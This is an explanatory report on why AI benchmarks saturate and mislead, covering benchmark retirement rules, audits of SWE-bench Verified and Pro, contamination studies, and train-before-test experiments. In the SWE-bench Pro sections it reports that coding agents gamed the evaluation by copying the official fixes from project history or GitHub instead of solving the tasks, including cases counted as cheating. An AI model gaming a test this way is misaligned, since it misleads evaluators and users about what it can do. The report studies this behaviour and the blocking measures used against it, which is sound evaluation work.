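One of their examples of a resistant test, the expert-written benchmark ARC-AGI, is also out of date. It had remained unsaturated despite long exposure, but the leading models have since nearly solved its first two versions. The slides better describe the first version as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end, which fits the third shape that Ott and colleagues found. A test can look durable for years because the kind of system that will solve it doesn't exist yet.

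Expert authorship probably helps mainly by making questions harder and their answers more reliable. If so, having experts write easy questions doesn't help, and comparing expert-written tests with crowdsourced ones partly means comparing hard tests with easy ones.

Arithmetic supports larger tests more strongly than the survey does, because quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error. But extra items help only if some leading models still get them wrong, so a test near its ceiling needs harder questions rather than more of the same. Expert-written tests tend to be small because expert time is expensive, so a benchmark developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between the two recommendations.

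Ott and colleagues sensibly suggest building benchmarks from several parts that cover different tasks, so that a specialised system can't saturate the whole. They compared 20 widely used datasets with 20 neglected ones and found that the popular ones had more parts and more often had their own leaderboard, but they didn't test whether datasets with these features took longer to saturate.

### Replacing the questions

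Many researchers think the underlying problem is that benchmark questions stay the same, and they propose to keep changing them. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend this, and cite Dynabench, BIG-Bench and HELM as projects with features that resist saturation. None of the three is among the 60 benchmarks they studied, so the recommendation doesn't come from their statistics. The two tests in their worked cases that get new questions, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, both count as saturated.

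*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest rules. Its 1,000 questions draw on recent material such as mathematics competitions, news articles and film synopses. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole test is replaced about every six months. The organisers keep new questions private for a month. They also limit the leaderboard to 40 or 50 models, because they have to rerun every model on the new questions.

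When White and colleagues wrote their paper, the best model scored 64.7% and the fifth-best 56.0%, which gives an index of about 0.6. By the time of Akhtar and colleagues' survey, the best score was about 79% and the top five were within 1.1 points of one another. Replacing questions makes leaked answers obsolete and may have helped keep scores below the ceiling, but it didn't keep the leading models' scores apart. A model that has learned a type of question has an advantage on new questions of that type, and even without such learning, models from companies of similar ability will get similar scores on any set of questions.

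Another approach is to have people look for questions that current models get wrong. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) introduced *Dynabench*, a web platform for this. People write questions and test them against a leading model, developers build better models, and the process repeats for several rounds. This is meant to make the test harder as models improve.

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) works out how far dynamic benchmarking can reduce error under generous assumptions. In each round, developers build a model whose error rate on the current data is at most ε, annotators find the cases it gets wrong, and the organisers add those cases to the data for the next round. At the end, the models vote on each answer. If ε were zero, three rounds would give a perfect result, because no two models would make the same mistake and every error would be outvoted.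 With a realistic ε, three rounds bring the error down to the order of ε². In some cases, no number of further rounds brings it below ε²/8.

The obstacle is that models can forget earlier hard cases. As the rounds accumulate, each batch of hard cases becomes a smaller share of the data, so a model can fail on an old batch and still stay within its permitted error. A more elaborate scheme runs the three-round process three times and combines the results. It reaches an error on the order of ε³ but needs nine rounds of human work. The error also levelled off above zero in simulations with two standard datasets, one of images and one of sentence pairs, even though a perfect score was possible on both.

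These results are about whether the process produces better models, and a benchmark that no longer does that might still rank models well. The finding about faulty labels is more relevant to measurement. If 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answers in the key, and a good model errs on 5% of the other 980, then keeping only the questions the model is marked wrong on leaves 49 real failures and nearly all of the 20 faulty questions. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to more than a quarter, and the noise ceiling falls accordingly. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models got wrong, which may help explain the many disputed answers in its chemistry and biology sections.

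Shirali and colleagues also review the experiments, whose results are mixed. Training on adversarially collected examples doesn't reliably make models better or more robust. A related method filters out the questions that a given model answers easily, but the resulting datasets can be biased or even saturate faster than ordinary ones.

### Deciding when to retire a test

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark developers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test, for instance once the leading systems are statistically indistinguishable. They also want leaderboards to publish margins of error and the spread of the top scores. Nobody appears to have tested whether such rules improve the choices people make, but they take little effort to adopt. They are most needed where a benchmark has a formal role, because Akhtar and colleagues note that regulators often can't update their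 lists of tests as fast as the tests become outdated.

The saturation index would be a poor basis for deciding when to retire a benchmark, because the result depends on whether the formula uses √n or n. LiveCodeBench would be due for replacement with √n but far from it with n. A question-by-question comparison of the leading models, with an ordinary margin of error, would be easier to defend. Organisers would also need to check how far scores are from the ceiling, so that they don't retire a test whose scores have merely stalled well below it.

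## Audits: flawed tests and leaked answers in coding benchmarks

Leaderboard statistics can show that the best systems have similar scores, but someone has to read the questions to find out whether they are sound. Several groups have done this for SWE-bench, a family of programming tests that companies use to compare their models.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. Each task begins with an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's maintainers have since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

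The patch must then pass every hidden test to count. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. Others already pass, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that programmers wrote most of these tests to confirm that their own fix worked, not to accept every fix that works.

Some of the original tasks were impossible for this reason, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. Three engineers read each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish 39% of these 500 in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

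### OpenAI's audit of the Verified set

Companies soon reported Verified scores with most major releases, but in the six months to February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The remaining problems might have been too hard for the models, or they might have been impossible for anyone to solve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit meant to settle this. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. When an engineer reported a flaw, another team checked it.

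They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details of the fix that weren't mentioned in the issue. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things that weren't requested in the issue. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a Python code checker. A user had complained that its diagrams left out variables' declared types. The maintainers' fix added a function called "get_annotation", which the hidden tests load by name. A model could correct the diagrams with a function called something else and still fail, because the tests would stop with an error before checking any diagrams. In a wide case from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests check three bugs that the maintainers had fixed at once, but the task describes only one of them.

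The audit found flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks, or 82 tasks. If no correct fix can pass those 82 and the other 418 tasks in the benchmark are sound, a flawless programmer would score 418 out of 500, which puts the noise ceiling at 83.6%. The best score at the time was about 13 tasks below that, so the remaining room for improvement would have been less than three percentage points, not the apparent 19.

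Other reviewers put the ceiling higher. In June 2025 Brand and Denain had estimated for Epoch AI that only 5% to 10% of Verified was faulty. They examined 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, judged 14 (35%) invalid and extrapolated. Applied to OpenAI's 138 tasks, that rate would give about 48 flawed ones and a ceiling of about 90%. The two audits therefore differ mainly in the share of difficult tasks judged unfair, and reasonable engineers can disagree about what a careful reader should infer from an issue. Epoch AI's page on its own runs of the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still mentions the older estimate.

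Scores have also passed the supposed ceiling of 83.6%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible, and Anthropic has since reached 93.9% on Verified. Even a model that solved all 418 other tasks would need to pass about 50 of the 82 flawed ones to score that high.

### Answers in the training data

A model can pass an unfair test if it has already learned what the test checks for. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies nearly half of the Verified tasks. One of these tasks requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding a parameter of that name in about version 4.1, so the model was drawing on the project's later history.

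OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every Verified task. GPT-5 could see the task and its solution, and had 15 turns to elicit details of them from the other model. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the original fix or the wording of the issue in more detail than guessing could explain. In the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

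This is good evidence that the training data for all three models included some of the tasks. That is unsurprising, since the code is public and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. It is much less clear how much the exposure raised the models' scores. OpenAI published examples instead of a count, and a model that can recite a fix when prompted may also be able to write it without having seen it, particularly when the fix takes a quarter of an hour.

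Contamination matters more when the tests are unfair. An able model can pass a sound task without having seen the answer, so remembering it adds little, but to pass the pylint task it has to guess or remember the name of the function. Once the leading models can solve nearly all the sound tasks, differences between their scores increasingly depend on guessing or remembering such details, which has little to do with programming.

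### The replacement and its retraction

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and each task includes a problem description and a list of requirements. When OpenAI questioned models, it had found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

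OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, after a second audit. Its July 2026 article *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* noted that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the overall share at "about 30%". The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space while the hidden test expects two.

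### How a model could score 80.3%

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best possible score ought to be about 70%, and yet a model had scored 80.3%. That is 587 tasks out of 731, so some of its passes must have been on tasks that OpenAI considered broken:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if nobody can pass them | 72.6% | 65.9% |
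| Broken tasks the model must have passed | At least 56 | At least 105 |
| Broken tasks where the main flaw is weak tests | About 30 | About 69 |
| Other broken tasks the model must have passed | At least 26 | At least 36 |

The score exceeds the ceiling partly because "broken" covers tests that are too lenient as well as tests that are too strict. In one Pro task, the model has to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that stores nothing and finds nothing would pass. Weak tests raise scores, so tasks with weak tests should not be subtracted from the ceiling. But there are too few of these tasks to explain the whole excess, even if the model passed all of them.

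Models can also pass tests that are too strict. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read each task's instructions and tests and judge whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail. On tasks that people had already classified, the models flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. They then flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro. The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. At the 31% rate, the model that scored 80.3% would have passed more than 50 of Pro's strict or misleading tasks, which is more than the table requires. Some of those passes will be lucky guesses or sensible readings of the surrounding code, and others may come from memory. Aggarwal and Hu leave it to later work to separate them.

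The remaining explanation is that models copied the answers during the test. A project's files include a record of past changes, and in Pro's original setup that record contained the fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how a model could search the record or download the corrected code from the web, and how the center blocked both for its own runs. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, looked for models that had copied answers. It classed more than 12% of the Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 attempts it reviewed as cheating, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

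Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), who made Pro, report the largest count in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They found that one leading model, which they don't name, had copied the official solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 are worth nearly 16 points, more than enough to raise a score from 70% to 80.3%. The model had also copied solutions to the 237 tasks, about two thirds of the total, that it could evidently solve itself.

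Nobody can tell from the published figures how much each explanation contributed to the 80.3%, and the explanations overlap. Copying is especially useful for passing a test that is too strict. The maintainers wrote the test for their own fix, so a copy of that fix passes even if the test is arbitrary, while an equally good solution that the model worked out itself may fail.

### Passes that nobody checked

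Both of OpenAI's audits were better at finding unfair failures than undeserved passes. The first covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it could not detect a task that o3 always passed with a bad patch. The second considered lenient tests, but its reviewers read only the 286 tasks that the filter selected.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, checked whether patches that had passed the tests for Verified tasks were correct. They used language models to write plausible but incorrect patches for these tasks, and then to write new tests that would catch them. The top 30 systems on the leaderboard had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about one in five. In one Django task, the program has to give a password to a database as text. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches that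 left out the conversion had passed. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

New tests can be unfair as well. *SWE-ABS* relies on the official fix to write them, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that its authors had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to how that fix behaved. *SWE-Proof* (2026) gives a higher figure for undeserved passes, 26.8%, but it counts a patch as wrong if any new test can tell it apart from the official fix. Two correct patches may well differ where the issue leaves the behaviour open. At the other end, *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems that put the rate at 7.8%. The true rate depends on what one is prepared to call wrong, but none of these figures is small next to the gaps between leading models. (Code can also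 be correct and still unwelcome to a project's maintainers, as the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) suggests.)

Undeserved passes and unfair failures partly cancel out. Aggarwal and Hu took 2,186 patches that had failed only the suspect tests on flagged tasks, had a language model loosen those tests, and ran the patches again. This time 61% passed, which would add a median of 45 tasks, or nine points, across the 30 submissions. They reasonably treat this as an upper limit, because weaker tests also let more bad patches through. When they forced the same model to loosen tests that seemed fair, 29% of the failed patches passed. *SWE-ABS*, which made the tests stricter, lowered the average system's score by 14.6 points. A Verified score of 75% may therefore be closer to the proportion of tasks properly solved than either correction alone suggests,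 partly because the two kinds of error happen to offset each other.

The ranking changes even when errors cancel out. All 30 systems changed places under the stricter tests, and 28 of 30 did under the looser ones, some by up to ten places. Systems with nearly equal scores swap places easily, so the number of changes is less worrying than it sounds, but a buyer who picked the top system would have chosen a different one under each set of tests.

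### Who does the auditing

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has a stake in which ones people trust. It chose which tasks to examine, which models to question, and when to retire each benchmark. In its favour, OpenAI presented its own model as the first sign of contamination in the first audit, and publicly reversed its own advice in the second.

Stronger support for OpenAI's estimate comes from Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI and had good reason to defend Pro. They reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or discarded 480 of them (66%). That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because about half of the 480 had faults in the grading software or the test environment, some of them minor. Excluding those and a miscellaneous group leaves 212 tasks with faulty instructions or tests. That is 29% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two lists may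 not contain the same tasks.

Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its index of coding agents (models that work with tools on their own). The index started in May 2026 with a hard subset of Pro as one of three tests. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced the subset with DeepSWE because some models had been copying fixes from the project history. According to The Decoder, the change raised OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 points to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on the Pro subset and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. Claude Code with another Anthropic model, Fable 5, came first with 77.

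Replacing one of the index's three tests therefore lifted OpenAI's entry past one of Anthropic's, though not into first place. The new test came from the firm that had accused Anthropic's models of cheating. That accusation has other support, since the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI both documented the same loophole, but a switch made for good reasons can still benefit particular companies. Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE too in October, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. On two of the index's three current tests, a passing attempt now scores zero if a check finds that the agent looked up the solution.

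### Scores on the repaired test

Even when an audit shows that a benchmark's scores are misleading, models may still be getting better at programming, and the history of Pro suggests that they are. Unfair tests were equally unfair to the model that scored 23.3% and the one that scored 80.3%, so they can't explain the rise between the two. Copying could explain part of the rise if later models copied more. But even if copying added 16 points to the later score and none to the earlier one, a rise of about 41 points would remain. Memorised solutions might explain some of that, but nobody has measured how much.

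Dan and colleagues then ran newer models on the repaired 642-task version. They cut off access to everything except the model itself, removed the project history and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%. These scores can't be compared directly with the old 80.3%, because the repairs often added a missing requirement to the instructions, which makes a task easier as well as fairer. The official solutions are also the same public ones as before, so models may remember some of them. Still, the models couldn't look up the patches on the web or in the project's history, and they nearly always produced a correct one.

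Repairing the test left it close to saturated for the leading models at its release, with five of the 11 systems scoring above 95.5%. Dan and colleagues therefore added a selection of 51 hard tasks, on which scores run from 52.9% to 98.0%. These tasks separate strong systems from weaker ones, but there are so few that a small difference could easily be luck, such as the one between Opus 5, which solved 50, and Claude Fable 5.1, which solved 47.

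## Experiments: separating general gains from gains specific to a test

A model that solves 99% of the tasks on a repaired coding test can evidently fix bugs like the ones in that test, but it may not have improved at other programming or at anything else. Researchers have tried to find out whether gains extend beyond a test by writing new questions to match an old one, giving all models the same training before comparing them, and checking whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others.

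### New pictures for old tests

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years raising scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures. They commonly adjusted their models using the same test pictures they reported results on, so some of the progress could have been specific to those pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this by building a new test set for each collection, following the original procedures as closely as possible. For ImageNet, the researchers took photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, and paid crowdworkers to check the labels under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers stood in for the students who had labelled the original pictures.

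Every model did worse on the new pictures, but the ranking hardly changed:

| Test | Model | Original score | New score | Drop | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1st, 1st |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23rd, 24th |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31st, 31st |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1st, 3rd |
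| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21st, 21st |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64th, 64th |

Recht and colleagues split the drop for each model into three parts:

drop = adaptation to the old test + extra difficulty of the new test + chance

Chance can't explain much of the drop, because the new ImageNet test has 10,000 pictures and a margin of error of about one point. The other two parts can't be separated in a single model, but comparing many models helps. If adaptation were the main cause, later models should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test, but they tended to lose the least. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with 1.69 extra points on the new one, and the figure for ImageNet was 1.11. Models' leads therefore generally grew on the new pictures, when they should have shrunk if luck or tuning had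 accounted for much of them.

The slopes make the later models look somewhat better than they are, because scores near 100% have little room to spread out. Converting each score into a position on a bell curve is one way to allow for this. On that scale, the CIFAR-10 models in the table fall by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. The ImageNet models fall by 0.31 to 0.36, with the best model falling slightly further than the others. Uniformly harder pictures would produce much the same result, so any extra overfitting in the later models can only be slight. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate pictures.

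This result is reassuring for anyone who uses a benchmark to choose between models, but less so for anyone who wants to know how often a model will be right. The best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90% on the new pictures, even on a lenient measure that counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. That drop is equal to about five years' progress. A slight difference in how people selected the pictures was enough to cause it, though nobody had set out to make them harder. The models had improved, but they were less robust than their scores suggested.

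### Why reusing the test did so little harm

The theory of test reuse allows for much worse overfitting than this. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that overfitting is milder in practice because image models tend to give the same answers to the same pictures. When a developer compares two models, luck can favour one of them only on the items where their results differ. On a 500-item test, two unrelated models that are each 80% accurate would differ on about 160 items, and luck alone would typically put their scores about 2.5 points apart. If they differed on only 20 items, the gap would typically be 0.9 points. Picking the higher scorer therefore inflates the score much less when the models are similar.

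The paper reports, from both theory and experiments, that a test set stays useful for longer when the models tested on it are similar. Similar models can still differ in quality, since two models that agree on 85% of the pictures can be up to 15 points apart in accuracy. The paper does not establish why image models are so alike or whether the same is true for other tasks. The explanation may therefore not apply to language models, which developers train on very different mixtures of text.

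### New arithmetic problems

A further worry with language models is that their training data contains the test. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, and by mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a close imitation called GSM1k. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from a language model. Others then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Another quality check and an adjustment to match the size of GSM8K's answers left 1,205 problems.

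The researchers also checked that the two sets were alike. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. With so few people, this check could easily miss a moderate difference in difficulty.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Several families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models, did worse at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about equally well on both sets. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K's test problems also tended to have larger drops. This correlation accounts for about a third of the variation, which suggests that memorised problems explain only part of the drops. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public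 leaderboard also did substantially worse on the new problems. This fits Goodhart's law, because they may have ranked highly partly by suiting the test.

The leading models might have done well because their developers were more careful about leaks, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic that leaks made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no overfitting, and it would be odd for a company to clean the training data of only its largest model. A model could also overfit and still be capable. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model with more than 25 times as many parameters.

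GSM1k therefore counts against the idea that leading models had merely memorised GSM8K. But the two tests are so similar that people could barely tell them apart, so any skill specific to this kind of problem helps equally on both. Greg Burnham made a related point about GPQA Diamond on Epoch AI's podcast. He was fairly sure that models with high scores could answer other questions of the same kind, but this is a much weaker claim than saying they can do a scientist's work.

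For the newest models, the comparisons are less careful. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse when OpenAI replaced the software flaws in ExploitBench with recent ones, but the new flaws may have been harder. The FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI come closer to the design that Recht and colleagues considered ideal, in which the makers of a test hide part of it from the start. Results on the withheld problems showed no sign of overfitting, but there were only 20 problems, too few to reveal anything but a large effect.

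### The same training for every model

Researchers can find skills that a matching test can't expose by removing the advantage that one model has from better preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this by preparing every model equally. They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, because around then developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to pretraining.

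Newer models may score higher simply because their developers used more computing power, so the researchers fitted an equation that allows for this:

A = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here A is the score, r is the score from guessing and C is the computing power used in pretraining. Below a threshold, c, a model does no better than guessing, and above it, α sets how fast scores rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

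The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, which means that they trained them further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models gained far more from this, and the newer models' lead on both tests disappeared. The same fine-tuned models also took five other tests:

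| Benchmark | Newer models' lead after equal training | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About zero | No |
| GSM8K | About zero | No |
| GPQA | 0.2 points or less | No |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 0.2 points or less | No |
| BBH (mixed hard tasks) | 1.5 points, or 60% of the original lead | No |
| MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU) | 2.4 points, or 81% | Yes |
| MATH, hardest level | Over 1 point, or 67% | Yes |

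The GPQA result is notable because the benchmark's makers restrict access to the questions and people considered it safe from contamination. Restricting access does not prevent training on the test task.

On MMLU Pro, most of the lead remained. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their training data was a poor match for the test, because most of its questions had four options and MMLU Pro questions have ten. When they cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, the remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The drop was modest, though, and it is just as possible that the newer models were better at the harder questions.

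### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

The clearest evidence comes from changing the format of a test while keeping its content. In a multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. In a "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. ARC, a set of school science questions (unrelated to ARC-AGI), and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use the cloze format, and newer models had no significant lead over older ones on either. When the researchers rewrote both tests as multiple-choice questions, the newer models had a large lead. When they gave MMLU in the cloze format, the newer models' lead on it disappeared.

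Memorised answers can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats. The newer models seem to have been better mainly at handling multiple-choice questions, with little sign that they knew more. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) adds that the training set for MMLU consists mostly of reading-comprehension questions, which would teach a model the format but few of the facts in MMLU's 57 subjects.

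Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the gap. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, except the smallest, to prepare them for the test, and the copies led the originals by about as much as the newer models had. When the researchers then trained the originals and the copies on the same material, the lead disappeared again. This makes it more plausible that test preparation caused the original gap, though it can't prove what companies did in private.

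Equal training also changed the models' rankings by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one model moved 21 places. The apparent gain since November 2023 in performance for a given amount of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

### How much of the lead was real

Newer models could still be better than older ones, because the comparison holds computing power fixed and newer models often had more of it. They could also have other advantages at equal computing power. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which had needed similar computing power to train, but it has about a ninth of the parameters and so is much cheaper to run.

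The finding of no remaining lead on GSM8K is also imprecise. In a related calculation, the researchers estimated the remaining lead at zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data would be compatible with a lead of about 6 points, nearly a third of the original 19.

A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems probably learns some mathematics, and so would a newer model whose developer had included similar problems in pretraining. Giving both models the same training removes the difference between them whether that training teaches useful arithmetic or only the habits of a test. For MMLU, the experiments with different formats show that much of the difference came from familiarity with multiple choice. There is no equivalent evidence for GSM8K, where the newer models' 19-point lead may include a good deal of real skill that older models could acquire through the same training.

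Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark through their choice of pretraining data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. A small program learns to predict these scores for the whole collection, and by default the method keeps the top-scoring tenth for training. The selected text may well be better for many purposes, but the method measures quality by similarity to the benchmarks.

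### Reasoning models after equal training

Wang and Heckel applied the idea to models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning makes an unsteady basis for comparison here. When they trained the same small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its score on MATH-500 differed by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They therefore used a form of reinforcement learning that needs almost no outside data:

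1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which mainly teaches it the format.
2. It then answers the benchmark's own questions repeatedly, without the answer key, and training rewards the answers that agree with its most common one.

The choice of the single question changed the result by less than one point. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained models on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

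Research groups had fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for reasoning, and their versions originally scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel gave every model, including the base model, the same two-step training, the lead almost vanished, and the base model beat some of the fine-tuned versions. An exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a much stronger model and kept a consistent advantage. This shows that the procedure doesn't simply make all models equal.

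The 27-point figure comes from scores in the groups' own papers, so differences in test conditions may account for some of it. One could also object that a base model should be expected to catch up when it gets some reinforcement learning, since several of the fine-tuned models owed their lead to it. But the two-step training supplies the correct answer to only one question, which can't teach a model much mathematics. Most of the ability must have been there already, and fine-tuning made it easier to use. Wherever the gain came from, it is still real for someone who has to use the model as it is.

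The same effect can make a model look worse than it is. On a test of clinical decisions based on hospital records, base models did poorly at first but were about as accurate as human doctors after the two-step training. A high score on a famous benchmark and a low one on an obscure one may therefore only mean that the model had more training on the first benchmark's format.

### Agreement between rankings

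If test preparation differs from model to model, benchmarks should rank the models differently, and equal preparation should make the rankings agree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the rankings before and after.

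They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which for two benchmarks is the share of model pairs that both put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 before training to 0.76 after it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average about 24% of model pairs before training and about 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairings of benchmarks. Some starting values were surprisingly low for tests of the same subject. The two mathematics benchmarks, for example, had a tau of 0.55 before training and 0.84 after it.

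Equal training therefore removed half of the disagreement, and differences in preparation are the most likely cause of that half. The choice of benchmarks probably contributed to this result, because the researchers left out six tests on which fine-tuning had produced odd results, such as no improvement in many of the models.

An organiser who trained all entrants before testing them would also leave developers with less to gain from preparing for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves a version of this. It shows that current benchmarks create a contest with no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing its strategy alone. If all models receive equal tuning before the test, there is exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and it ranks models by their underlying quality. In practice, the organiser needs suitable training data and permission to train the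 models, which some commercial companies don't readily give.

### A common factor

Strong agreement between rankings suggests that one broad ability underlies most of the scores. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt looked for this ability using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale that accounts for the most variation in a table of scores. Across the 24 benchmarks, one scale accounted for 70% of the variation before equal training and 86% afterwards, or 93% afterwards among Qwen models alone.

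This is the best evidence against the claim that gains are narrow. If developers mostly taught to individual tests, a high score on one would be a weak predictor of scores on the others. The remaining 30% before training leaves some room for narrow gains, and its fall to 14% after training suggests that much of it came from differences in preparation.

However, a common factor can appear even if the abilities have nothing to do with one another. Suppose scores on two benchmarks both rise by 10 points a year over four yearly generations of models. Within each generation, the scores have a spread of 5 points on each benchmark, and a model's score on one gives no clue to its score on the other. The correlation across all the models is still

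125 / (125 + 25) = 0.83

where 125 is the variance between generations and 25 the variance within them. Anyone who pools old and new models will find a strong common factor as long as everything improves. The 61 models in this study range from Pythia, with 70 million parameters, to Qwen models with 14 billion, and the common scale rises with the computing power used in pretraining. To a large extent, then, the factor separates big models from small ones.

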